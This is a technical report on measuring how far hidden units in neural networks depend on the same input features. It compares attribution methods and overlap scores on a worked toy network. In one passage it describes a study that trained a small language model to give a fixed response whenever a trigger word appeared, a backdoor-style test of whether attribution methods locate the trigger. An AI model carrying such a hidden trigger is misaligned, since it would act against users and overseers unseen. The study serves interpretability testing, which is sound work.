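# Entangled hidden units in neural networks: measuring shared input dependence and what it means for interpretation

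## Hidden units and the inputs they share

A neural network computes its output from its input in stages, and its hidden units are the numbers it computes along the way. Two hidden units often depend on the same parts of the input, such as the same pixels of an image or the same columns of a medical record. Some researchers call a layer "entangled" when many of its units do this, and suspect that entanglement makes a network harder to understand and perhaps less safe to rely on. Whether they are right depends largely on what "entangled" means, and people have used the word in at least six different ways.

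Hidden units are arranged in layers, and every unit in a layer receives the same list of numbers, either the network's input or the values of the previous layer. The unit multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and usually adds a constant. It then applies a nonlinear function. Without this step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. A training algorithm sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them gradually to improve the outputs, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a given unit computes. A unit's activation is its value on one input, and the activations of d units together form a point in activation space, the term used in *Towards a mathematical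 theory of superposition* (2026) and by most of the field.

Most papers use "neuron" for what this report calls a "hidden unit". *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho et al., 2022) uses "neuron" both for dense-layer units, each of which has a weight on every output of the previous layer, and for the entries of the grids that image networks compute by sliding one small set of weights across a picture.

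Why look at units one by one? The hope, as Lawrence Chan (2024) describes it in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, is to explain what each small component does and then put the explanations together into an account of the whole. If every unit stood for exactly one concept, Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, understanding a network would be no harder than characterising all its units and the connections between them. That is a long list, but a finite one. And there are tools for the job. One can collect the examples that activate a unit most strongly, synthesise an input that activates it more strongly still, or delete the unit and see what gets worse. (If one unit in an image classifier detects dogs and no other unit does, the classifier ought to get worse at dogs without it.)

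It hasn't gone smoothly. GPT-2, an early language model, has about 307,000 neurons, and when researchers had the later model GPT-4 write short explanations for them, only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of the variance, a figure that Chan cites. That is under 2%. Much of the field has since moved to other units of analysis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, though *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) still treats the match between single neurons and single concepts as a fundamental open question. (The move has also made a mess of the word "feature", for which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings inside a network. An *input feature* is just one entry of the input, such as a pixel.)

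### Three units and four inputs

The network below is small enough to check on paper. It has four inputs, x1 to x4, and one layer of three hidden units.

| Unit | Formula | Value at (3, 1, 2, 0) | Value at (1, 3, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 4 | 4 |
| B | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 | 0 |
| C | ReLU(x3 + x4) | 2 | 2 |

C shares no input with A or B. A and B both depend on x1 and x2, but they compute different things. A is a sum, so swapping the 3 and the 1 leaves it at 4. B is a difference, and the same swap takes it from 2 to 0.

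In a network too large to read off like this, one needs a score for how much each input feature affects each unit on a given example. Such a score is an *attribution*. The simplest version is a derivative: raise the input by a tiny amount and see how fast the unit's value moves. All of a unit's attributions on one example, in order, make up its *attribution vector*. At (3, 1, 2, 0) the vectors are:

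- A: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- B: (1, −1, 0, 0)
- C: (0, 0, 1, 1)

The attribution vectors of a layer's units form the rows of a table of derivatives, the layer's *Jacobian*. When the inputs are pixels, one can draw an attribution vector over the image as a *saliency map*. A unit's *support* is the set of inputs on which its attribution is not zero. In practice, the support includes only inputs whose attribution exceeds some threshold, since training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero.

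*Attribution overlap* is the degree to which two units' attributions fall on the same input features. A and B overlap completely because both have the support {x1, x2}, and neither overlaps with C. Here, *entangled* units are those with high attribution overlap.

Two units can have orthogonal attribution vectors and still depend on the same inputs. The dot product of A's vector with B's is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the vectors are orthogonal, although A and B depend on exactly the same inputs. A's vector is also orthogonal to C's, but in this case because the two units have no inputs in common. Units can also share inputs when each is *specialised*, with its attributions concentrated on few inputs. For example, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(2 × x1) each depend only on x1, so they overlap completely.

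### One example or a whole dataset

Two units can overlap on one example and not on another. At (3, 1, 2, 0), B overlapped with A completely. At (1, 3, 2, 0), x1 − x2 is −2, so B is zero and stays at zero after a small change in either input. All its derivatives are therefore zero, so its support is empty and it overlaps with no other unit.

Overlap across a dataset can be measured by computing the overlap on each example and taking the average, or by pooling each unit's attributions over all the examples and then comparing the units. These two methods can give opposite extremes. For example, B and its mirror image, ReLU(x2 − x1), are never active at the same time, so they don't overlap on any single example and their average overlap is zero. But when attributions are pooled over the two examples in the table, both units have the support {x1, x2}, so they overlap completely. The average describes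 what two units share while the network processes one input, while the pooled measure is the better guide to how far a fault in x1 could spread.

The goal of *TANGOS*, a training method for tabular data (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is for different units to depend on different features on each input. In *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022) caution against reading too much into one example, because two independent units can have very similar maps on an input where their concepts happen to coincide. In a photograph of a red ball on grass, for example, a unit for redness and a unit for roundness will both depend on the ball's pixels. In a photograph of a white plate against a red wall, the redness unit would depend on the wall and the roundness unit on the plate.

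### Four other things that people call entanglement

**Correlated activations.** Two units are correlated when their values rise and fall together over a dataset. Suppose a dataset records the same two measurements twice, so that x3 always equals x1 and x4 always equals x2. Then A equals C on every row, so they are perfectly correlated, but their overlap is zero because changing x1 alone does not change C. For the opposite case, let x1 be 3 or 5 and x2 be −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. A takes the values 2, 4, 4, 6 while B takes 4, 2, 6, 4. Both units are active on every row and overlap completely, but their correlation is zero.

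This matters for any method that uses only activations. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) infer how redundant a layer's code is from the covariance matrix of its activations. If the eigenvalues fall off steeply, the units vary together in only a few patterns. For A and C with the duplicated columns, a single eigenvalue accounts for all the variance, so the layer looks as redundant as it could be even though no two units share an input.

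**Polysemantic units.** A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic unit responds to one. Polysemanticity is a property of a single unit, whereas overlap is a relation between two. Suppose x3 is a patient's fever in degrees and x4 is the number of letters in the patient's surname. C increases with either, so it is polysemantic, but it overlaps with neither A nor B. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a rule that fits this example: if input features are independent and do not interact in the process behind the data, one can confidently call a unit that combines them polysemantic. Applying the rule requires knowing what the inputs represent as well as the weights. If x1 and x2 are the brightness of the left and right halves of a small image patch, then A measures total brightness and B detects an edge with the light on the left,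 so each unit responds to one concept even though the two overlap completely.

Räuker and colleagues use "entanglement" in their survey to mean polysemanticity at the scale of a whole layer, but the papers on saliency maps use the word differently.

A layer in superposition represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts concepts as superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each concept's value to within a stated tolerance. Its smallest example stores two concepts, f1 and f2, in one number, h = f1 − f2. Each concept is independently 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0. The decoder uses ReLU(h) to recover f1 and ReLU(−h) to recover f2. It errs only when both concepts are present, because they cancel and h is 0, as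 it is when both are absent. It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the concepts are.

Two such units without the ReLU, x1 − x2 and x3 − x4, together hold four recoverable concepts, which is superposition. Their attribution vectors are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), so their overlap is zero.

For the reverse, take A and B, again without the ReLU. In the plane whose axes are A and B, the input x1 points along (1, 1) and x2 along (1, −1), at right angles. Nothing is crowded: half the sum of A and B gives back x1, and half the difference gives back x2. Shi and colleagues use essentially this arrangement, two perpendicular directions turned by 45°, to show that units can be polysemantic without superposition. It is equally a case of complete attribution overlap without superposition. In the table of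 weights, attribution overlap is a matter of comparing rows, one per unit, and superposition a matter of comparing columns, one per concept. (That neat picture holds only while the concepts are the inputs themselves. In a trained network nobody supplies the list of concepts.)

The two can occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and found that units shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic as the concepts became rarer. When the concepts were rarest, ten of them fitted into five units, with each concept corresponding to a pair of units. Five units form exactly ten pairs, so if each concept has its own pair, each unit carries four concepts and any two units share exactly one.

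Chan thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real networks, but he lists other causes, such as the rotated directions described above and nonlinear ways of storing a concept. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

**Mixed generative factors.** A generative factor is a property that varies independently in the process that made the data, such as an object's position or size. Research on *disentangled* representations tries to train networks in which each hidden unit, or latent variable, tracks one factor. For example, if a bar lies on a line with its right end at x1 and its left end at x2, then A is twice the position of the bar's centre and B is the bar's length. Each unit tracks one factor perfectly, although the two overlap completely. Replacing them with ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) removes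 the overlap, but then both units change when the bar moves and when it grows about its centre. Training this network to reduce overlap would therefore undo its disentanglement.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, encountered overlapping saliency maps with images of simple shapes. A shape's edge pixels reflect both its position and its scale, so units that encode them separately can still have saliency maps in the same place.

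(There is at least one more usage. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) takes up an "entanglement" in which certain neurons separate highly similar inputs. That concerns one unit's response to pairs of inputs, and has no direct bearing on whether two units share any.)

### Where the question came from

Interest in overlap grew out of attempts to explain networks that have no labelled output. Such a network produces a list of latent units, and Bertolini and colleagues treated each unit as a separate output and looked for the inputs it depends on. They expected the attributions of independent units to overlap little. In the same year, Crabbé and van der Schaar drew saliency maps for individual latent units, saw several units concentrated on the same part of an image, and judged the maps hard to interpret. Crabbé and van der Schaar then worked with Jeffares and colleagues to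 draw the maps for an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits with ten units in its second-to-last layer. The group called the units' dependence on the image "highly entangled" and proposed penalising overlap during training.

Their main aim was better prediction on new data, with interpretability as a possible later use. But the word "entangled" also suggests two further claims, which need separate tests. One is that less overlap makes a unit *easier to interpret*, meaning that a person who knows which inputs the unit depends on can say more accurately what it computes. This is partly right, since ten saliency maps that all cover the same digit do little to distinguish the units. But the bar's centre and length were clear concepts even with complete overlap, and removing the overlap made them harder to see.

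The other claim is that less overlap makes a unit *safer to rely on*, meaning that its value still represents what people think it does when inputs change or break. A unit can be easy to describe and still fail this test. If the sensor behind x1 breaks, A and B both go wrong while C is unaffected, which is a reason to prefer separate inputs. But overlap can help when the units themselves fail. Marshall and Kirchner argue that when random units drop out, a code with overlap can recover the lost information and a code with one unit per input cannot. In the example network, if C fails, no other unit carries information about x3 or x4.

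## Finding which inputs a hidden unit depends on

Most attribution methods were designed to explain a network's output, such as which pixels led a classifier to answer "dog" or which columns of a medical record raised a predicted risk. The same mathematics applies to values computed earlier in the network, so one can treat a hidden unit as the output and run the method as usual, as Bertolini and colleagues did. *Neuron Attribution*, a documentation page for the popular software library Captum, lists versions of about ten methods that work this way.

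Hidden units, unlike outputs, don't usually come with labels, and Crabbé and van der Schaar saw no principled way to pick one unit to explain. They therefore explain a whole layer at once, using a sum in which each unit is weighted by its own activation on the example. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use an unweighted sum of the Jacobian's rows in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. Both methods produce a single map with little computation, but measuring overlap requires a separate map for each unit. In the example network at (2, 1, 1, 0), the rows add up to (2, 0, 1, 1). The entry for x2 is zero because A's 1 and B's −1 cancel, although x2 affects both units.

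### Four formulas

Here h is the unit's value, x is the example, and b is a *baseline*, an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image or a row of zeros.

| Method | Score for input i | Gradient calculations per unit and example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂h/∂xᵢ at x | 1 |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ × ∂h/∂xᵢ at x | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt | usually 20 to 300 |
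| Gradient SHAP | average of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂h/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) over random b and t | one per random draw |

The gradient is the derivative computed above for A, B and C. One backward pass gives a hidden unit's scores for all inputs, so a layer of 500 units takes 500 passes per example. The method assumes that tiny changes in the inputs are the ones that matter. The gradient also depends on the inputs' units of measurement. Recording x1 in centimetres instead of metres divides its gradient by 100, so a threshold on gradients makes sense only once the inputs share a scale.

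Gradient times input removes the dependence on scale. It assumes that the slope at x also holds all the way down to zero. At (2, 1, 1, 0) the example network gives:

| Unit | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| B | 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0, 0) |
| C | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

In each row, the last column adds up to the unit's value. But C's entry there omits x4 because x4 happens to be zero, even though raising x4 would raise C. A zero can carry a lot of information, as a heart rate of zero does in the example given by *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests such cases with small networks built to have known mechanisms, and gradient times input did badly on the test where zeros mattered.

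Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017) replaces the slope at x with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline b to x. It assumes that b is a sensible point of comparison and that the inputs along the line are meaningful. Gradient SHAP relaxes the first assumption by drawing many baselines at random, typically from the data, along with a random point on each line. With a single fixed baseline, its average equals integrated gradients, as the formula in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) shows.

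Integrated gradients also satisfies *completeness*, which means the scores add up to h(x) − h(b), the change in the unit between the baseline and the example. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up slope times distance along a path gives the total change. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), a unit with a constant term, has value 2 at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, but gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 1, which add up to 3. On the line from a baseline of zero, the unit is off for the first third, so the average slope is 2/3 and integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2. For Gradient SHAP, the scores add up to the change from the unit's *average* value over the baselines, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) explains.

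Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose a second-layer unit computes the smaller of x1 and x2, where x1 is 1 and x2 is 3. From a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients credits x1 with the whole change. The Shapley method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes, which gives each input half. Both splits are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". The choice matters a good deal for measuring overlap, because it determines whether x2 counts as an input this unit shares with its neighbours. The axioms don't settle the choice either. The 2017 paper argued that only methods based on paths satisfy a short list of desirable properties, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients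 Method* that this claim is false for neural networks without a further axiom.

### When the gradient vanishes

At (1, 2, 1, 0), B is off and its gradient is zero, as it was at (1, 3, 2, 0). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also gives every input a score of zero, because B is off along the whole line. With a baseline of (2, 1, 1, 0), B falls from 1 to 0 over the first half of the line, and x1 and x2 each score −0.5. The Shapley method finds both inputs even with a baseline of zeros, giving x1 a score of 0.5 and x2 a score of −0.5, because in one of the two orders x1 switches B on before x2 switches it off. Captum also has a setting for attributing the weighted sum before the ReLU. The gradient of that sum is (1, −1, 0, 0) on every example.

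B is off here because x2 exceeds x1, but a small change in either input doesn't affect its output. B therefore depends on x1 and x2 in one sense but not in another. The gradient measures how sensitive B is to each input at this point, while explaining why B is off requires a comparison with a case where it is on.

Lee and colleagues tested conflicts of this kind, in which one feature cancels another. On their hand-built networks, the gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175, against 0.055 for a sampled version of the Shapley method. On trained networks, integrated gradients did about as well as the Shapley method (0.060 against 0.068). This may be because a trained network spreads each conflict over several units, so some gradient remains. If so, the improvement would help little in explaining a single unit, because there are no other units to supply the missing gradient.

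Yes/no features cause a worse failure. Consider a unit that computes

s(x) = ReLU(10x − 4.5) − ReLU(10x − 5.5),

where x is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. Below x = 0.45 both terms are zero. Between 0.45 and 0.55 only the first is active, so s climbs with a slope of 10. Above 0.55 the two slopes cancel and s stays at 1. The unit therefore separates smokers from non-smokers perfectly, but its gradient is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1. Pooling the gradients over the dataset would not reveal the dependence, because they are zero on every row.

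Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 detects the dependence if it uses enough steps. The slope is 10 on a tenth of the line, so the average slope is 1 and so is the score. Five evenly spaced points (0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1) all miss the ramp and give a score of 0. By the completeness property, the scores should add up to 1, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum to catch such errors. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Captum uses 50 steps by default for integrated gradients, but only five random draws for Gradient SHAP. If every baseline is 0, each draw has a one-in-ten chance of landing on the ramp, so all five would miss it 59% of the time.

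The baseline matters too. For a non-smoker, the smoking input equals a baseline of 0, so integrated gradients gives smoking a score of zero even if the unit depends on it. Gradient SHAP with real patients as baselines compares some non-smokers with smokers, so it detects the dependence given enough draws.

(No patient has x = 0.5, of course. With a yes/no feature one can simply flip it and see whether the unit changes, a method called ablation. It takes a run of the network for every input, and it has a blind spot of its own: if either of two features is enough to switch a unit fully on, removing one while the other is present changes nothing.)

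In text, the points along the line used by integrated gradients are even less like real inputs, because points between word embeddings don't correspond to words. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. In the version of the model that obeyed the trigger most reliably, ablation scored 1.0, the maximum, and integrated gradients scored 0.04.

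### Reading the weights instead

A first-layer unit's weights show which inputs it can depend on, so no examples are needed. B's weights are (1, −1, 0, 0) whether B is on or off. Its weight on x3 is 0, so changing x3 never affects B.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) used this in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, which introduced a method called Neural Interaction Detection. They were looking for inputs that interact, meaning that their joint effect on the output is not a sum of separate effects. Inputs can interact only if their paths through the network meet at some hidden unit. The method therefore scores a set of inputs at each first-layer unit k as

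strength = zₖ × (smallest |wₖᵢ| among the inputs i in the set),

and adds up the strengths over all the units. Here wₖᵢ is the unit's weight on input i. The factor zₖ is the unit's influence on the output, which one gets by taking the absolute values of all the later weights and multiplying the layers together. For ReLU networks, zₖ is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit.

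Why the smallest weight? A unit with weights of 5 and 0.01 hardly combines its two inputs, and making the 5 larger wouldn't alter that. The mean would score the pair at about 2.5, the minimum at 0.01. Tsang and colleagues tried six kinds of average on ten synthetic functions, and the minimum recovered the most true interactions before the first false one. If the example network's output is A + B + C, every zₖ is 1. The pair {x1, x2} then scores 2, because it meets in both A and B, while {x3, x4} scores 1 and {x1, x3} scores 0. (These are inputs that share a unit, whereas overlap concerns units that share an input.)

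On the ten functions, the method separated interacting from non-interacting pairs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Additive Groves, a far slower method based on decision trees, scored 0.87. This is good evidence that first-layer weights contain information about which inputs interact, but training included a penalty that helped by pushing unimportant weights towards zero. Without such a penalty, nearly every weight is non-zero and every unit seems to depend on every input. The method also has trouble with interlocking pairs such as x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3.

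Weights are a rougher guide in deeper layers. For the second-layer unit ReLU(A + B), multiplying the absolute weights along each path and summing over paths gives 2 for both x1 and x2. But at (2, 1, 1, 0), A + B equals 2 × x1, so the gradient with respect to x2 is zero. At (1, 2, 1, 0), B is zero and the unit depends equally on x1 and x2. The weights give an upper limit on how strongly the unit can depend on each input, but its actual dependence has to be measured on specific examples.

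### Raw inputs or an earlier layer

Everything so far attributes a unit to the network's raw inputs. One can also stop at an earlier hidden layer and take the derivative of the unit with respect to the units there. (Attributions to the preceding layer are also the starting point for contribution vectors, with which researchers divide a unit into parts.)

Whether two units overlap can depend on which layer their behavior is attributed to. Suppose one second-layer unit depends only on A and another only on B. They share nothing in the first layer but overlap completely in the raw inputs, since A and B both depend on x1 and x2. The raw inputs are the right choice when the concern is a broken sensor, while the earlier layer is better for finding which intermediate results two units share. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) similarly argues that, in image networks, attributions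 to any layer are reasonable and reflect different stages of processing.

In image networks, an earlier layer is a stack of coarse grids, one per channel. Bertolini and colleagues combine the channels into one grid and stretch it to the size of the picture. Their maps from deeper layers concentrate on recognisable parts such as eyes and noses, which makes them easier to read than pixel-level maps. This method is only roughly accurate because it matches each grid cell to the pixels directly beneath it, while a cell deep in the network depends on a much wider area.

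### Do attributions reflect what the network learned?

A map can look convincing and owe nothing to training. If a method multiplies gradients by the input, the outline of a dog will show through even when the gradients are random. Bertolini and colleagues devised a *noise score* to check for this. With A(x) as the attribution map for a real image, averaged over a layer's units and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

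N = average over the map of |A(x) − A(noise)|,

where "noise" is an image of random pixels. A score of 0 means that the network's map for a photograph is the same as its map for static. For comparison, they also computed the score between two noise images.

They first compared a trained image classifier, ResNet18, with an untrained copy. Plain gradients gave clearly different scores for the two networks from the earliest layers on. Activation times gradient, which applies gradient times input at any layer, distinguished the networks only in deeper layers. Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights a layer's channels by their gradients, did so only in very deep layers.

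Next they replaced the weights of one ResNet18 layer at a time with random values and left the rest as trained. The results cover ten such networks, plus the intact network and a fully random one. Accuracy ranged from 74.2% for the intact network down to zero. The noise score, averaged over 25 images, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with top-1 accuracy (the first guess is right) and 0.89 with top-5 accuracy (the right answer is among the first five).

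Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Eight of the twelve networks had a top-1 accuracy below 2%, and a rank correlation gives the order of 0.2% and 0.3% as much weight as the order of 30% and 64%. The score also describes a whole layer's combined map, so it could miss a few units with meaningless attributions. It is best used to rule out methods that give the same map before and after training, since these clearly can't show what a unit learned to depend on. A method that passes may still pick out the wrong pixels.

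### How reliable the methods are

There is little disagreement about which inputs an active first-layer unit depends on, because its gradient is its row of weights. Lee and colleagues tested seven methods on networks that computed a plain weighted sum, and all seven had errors at or near zero. Disagreements start with deeper units, whose gradients vary across the input space.

Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran ordinary integrated gradients on 500 images with three common baselines and scored the results by inserting and deleting the highest-ranked pixels. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score, from 0.156 with a black image to 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*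 (2025) found a similar pattern in medical data, where attributions got steadily worse as the baseline moved from a realistic healthy version of the same case towards zeros. Captum uses zeros by default, so anyone measuring overlap with integrated gradients should at least check whether the result holds with a second baseline.

Reliability is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct scores for a real network. The usual test removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that the result depends on how many pixels are removed at a time and what replaces them. Completeness can't serve as the test either, because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, methods designed to be complete pass it trivially.

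The most direct evidence comes from changing something inside a network and comparing the effect with the attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features that a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to find patterns in activations, had extracted from a language model. Steering the model along features with larger attributions tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.28. The sign of an attribution did not reliably indicate the direction of the effect. In the half of the study that used a linear classifier, the classifier's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. The study tested attributions *to* internal features, not from a hidden unit back to its inputs, so the numbers may not carry over. Still, the results suggest that the rough size of an attribution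 is more trustworthy than its sign, and that small differences between two units' maps may not be meaningful.

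## Scoring the overlap between units

Once every unit has an attribution vector, measuring overlap means reducing two vectors to one number. There are several ways to do this. They disagree even about the three-unit network, where the formulas show plainly that A and B share both their inputs and that C shares nothing with either of them. With the gradients at (3, 1, 2, 0), four common scores come out like this:

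| Score | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute cosine | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(They do agree on easy cases. ReLU(x1) and ReLU(2 × x1) score 1 on all four.)

### Signed and absolute cosine

The *signed cosine* is the dot product of two attribution vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1, and doubling all of one unit's attributions doesn't change it. For A and B it is 0, because their agreement on x1 cancels their disagreement on x2.

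If one adds a little independent noise of the same size to every input, the signed cosine of two units' gradients equals the correlation between the resulting changes in the units. The zero for A and B therefore means that noise in x1 and x2 changes them in uncorrelated ways, but they may still depend on the same inputs.

The signed cosine also varies with the attribution method and the example. Gradient times input at (2, 1, 1, 0) gives A the vector (2, 1, 0, 0) and B the vector (2, −1, 0, 0), so the cosine is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. At (3, 1, 2, 0), the cosine is 0.8. Wherever both units are active, it equals (x1² − x2²)/(x1² + x2²). This can be anywhere from just above 0 to 1, even though both units always depend on the same two inputs.

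The *absolute cosine* is the same calculation applied to the absolute values of the attributions. It gives A and B a score of 1 at both of these points, with either method. It is 0 only when two units have no inputs in common, so it comes closest to what "attribution overlap" means here. It also ignores the signs of attributions, which were less trustworthy than their rough size in the steering experiment described above. But it can't distinguish A and B, which compute a sum and a difference, from two copies of the same unit, so a high score is evidence of shared inputs but not of duplication.

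Jeffares and colleagues say that TANGOS penalises the cosine similarity between units' attributions, but their formula leaves it unclear whether the absolute-value bars go around each vector, which gives the absolute cosine, or around the whole dot product, which gives the size of the signed cosine. Their stated range of 0 to 1 fits both readings. Their aim that units should attend to "non-overlapping subsets of input features" suggests the absolute cosine, but the word "orthogonalization" in the method's name suggests the size of the signed one. A and B incur the largest possible penalty on the first reading and none on the second. Anyone comparing numbers with theirs would need to check the released code.

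### Pearson correlation and shared support

Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's mean and then takes the signed cosine. At (3, 1, 2, 0), A's gradient becomes (½, ½, −½, −½) and C's becomes (−½, −½, ½, ½). These are exact opposites, so A and C, which share no inputs, get the lowest possible score of −1, while A and B, which share all their inputs, get 0.

Two units that each depend evenly on k of d inputs, with none in common, have a correlation of −k/(d − k). This is −1 for two inputs out of four but only −0.02 for two out of 100, so the negative score is a serious problem for tables with few columns and a slight one for images in which each unit depends on a few pixels. The correlation is also undefined for a unit that weights every input equally, because subtracting the mean leaves only zeros.

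Crabbé and van der Schaar used Pearson correlation to compare the saliency maps of latent units, and took a low value as a sign that the units respond to distinct parts of the image. They computed the attributions using Gradient SHAP with a black image as the baseline, so a black pixel gets an attribution of zero for every unit. In a mostly black image, these zeros pull the mean attributions towards zero, which brings the correlation close to the signed cosine.

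Keeping the signs of the correlations is a bigger problem here than it was for A and B. The networks were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress each input into a few latent units and rebuild the input from them. These units can take positive or negative values, so flipping a unit's sign and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights would leave the reconstructions unchanged. But it would reverse the sign of every correlation between that unit and the others. An average of signed correlations therefore depends partly on a choice of sign that doesn't affect what the network does.

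The *Jaccard index* uses only the supports. It divides the number of inputs that two units share by the number that at least one of them depends on. A and B score 2/2, and A and C score 0/4. This score is the easiest to explain, but it can depend heavily on the threshold for counting an input as part of a support. For example, two units with gradients (5, 0.01, 0, 0) and (0.01, 5, 0, 0) have a Jaccard index of 1 with a threshold of zero and 0 with a threshold of 0.1. Their absolute cosine is 0.004, which seems fair for two units that have almost nothing in common.

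The index can also overstate overlap. If the gradients are (5, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 5, 0), a threshold of 0.1 gives an index of 1/3, while the absolute cosine is only 0.04. It makes sense to report the index at two or three thresholds alongside the absolute cosine.

### What scores to expect by chance

An average absolute cosine of 0.6 in a layer is about what one would get from random numbers, though it sounds like a lot of overlap.

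Two vectors of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 have an absolute cosine of about 0.64, however many inputs there are. The average absolute value of an entry is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the product of two entries has an average absolute value of 2/π, or about 0.64. The absolute cosine adds up these absolute values. In the signed cosine, most of the positive and negative products cancel, and the result has a typical absolute value of about √(2/(πd)) for d inputs. That is 0.08 for 100 inputs and 0.03 for the 784 pixels of a small digit image.

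A signed cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that units have separated. With 100 inputs, two units will usually have a signed cosine near zero even if each depends on every input. If the average signed cosine fell from 0.5 to 0.08, the units would be about as orthogonal as random vectors, but the absolute cosine could still be 0.64.

The overlap expected by chance is lower when each unit's attributions are concentrated on fewer inputs. If each unit depends on a randomly chosen fraction q of the inputs, the expected absolute cosine is about 0.64 × q and the expected Jaccard index is about q/(2 − q).

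| Share of inputs each unit depends on | Absolute cosine by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 1 |

These figures assume normally distributed attributions. If each unit's attributions were all the same size, the last cosine, which uses absolute values, would be 1. A more dependable baseline for a real network is to shuffle each unit's attributions separately among the inputs and recompute the score, which preserves how concentrated the attributions are but destroys any alignment between units. Some overlap above this baseline may still be uninformative. For example, every unit in a digit classifier is likely to depend more on the middle of the picture than on the blank border.

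There is a floor as well as a chance level. A layer with more units than inputs can't give each unit an input of its own. For N units and d inputs (with N larger than d), the average absolute cosine over all pairs can't fall below

(N/d − 1)/(N − 1).

For 100 units and ten inputs, this is 0.09. The layer reaches this value when every unit depends on a single input and ten units depend on each input.

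### Scores for a whole layer

One can also start from an input and ask how many units depend on it. In an appendix, Crabbé and van der Schaar do this with an *entropy*. For one input on one example, they take the size of each unit's attribution and divide it by the total over all units, which gives unit j a share pⱼ. The entropy is

S = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

The entropy of the shares is 0 when one unit has the entire share and ln N when N units have equal shares. Shares are undefined for inputs on which every unit has zero attribution, so those inputs are excluded.

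In the example network at (3, 1, 2, 0), A and B each account for half of the dependence on x1, and likewise for x2, so the entropy for each of these inputs is ln 2, or 0.69. Only C depends on x3 and x4, so their entropy is 0. The average over the four inputs is 0.35, against a maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. Raising e to the power of an input's entropy gives the effective number of units that depend on it, which is two for x1 and one for x3. This number is more useful than a pairwise score to someone worried about a broken sensor, although it doesn't show which units overlap.

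The main weakness of the entropy measure is that it depends on the scale of the weights. If we divide B's incoming weights by 100 and multiply the weight on B in the next layer by 100, the network's output stays exactly the same, and A and B still have an absolute cosine of 1. But B's share of x1 falls to about 1%, and the entropy of x1 drops from 0.69 to 0.06.

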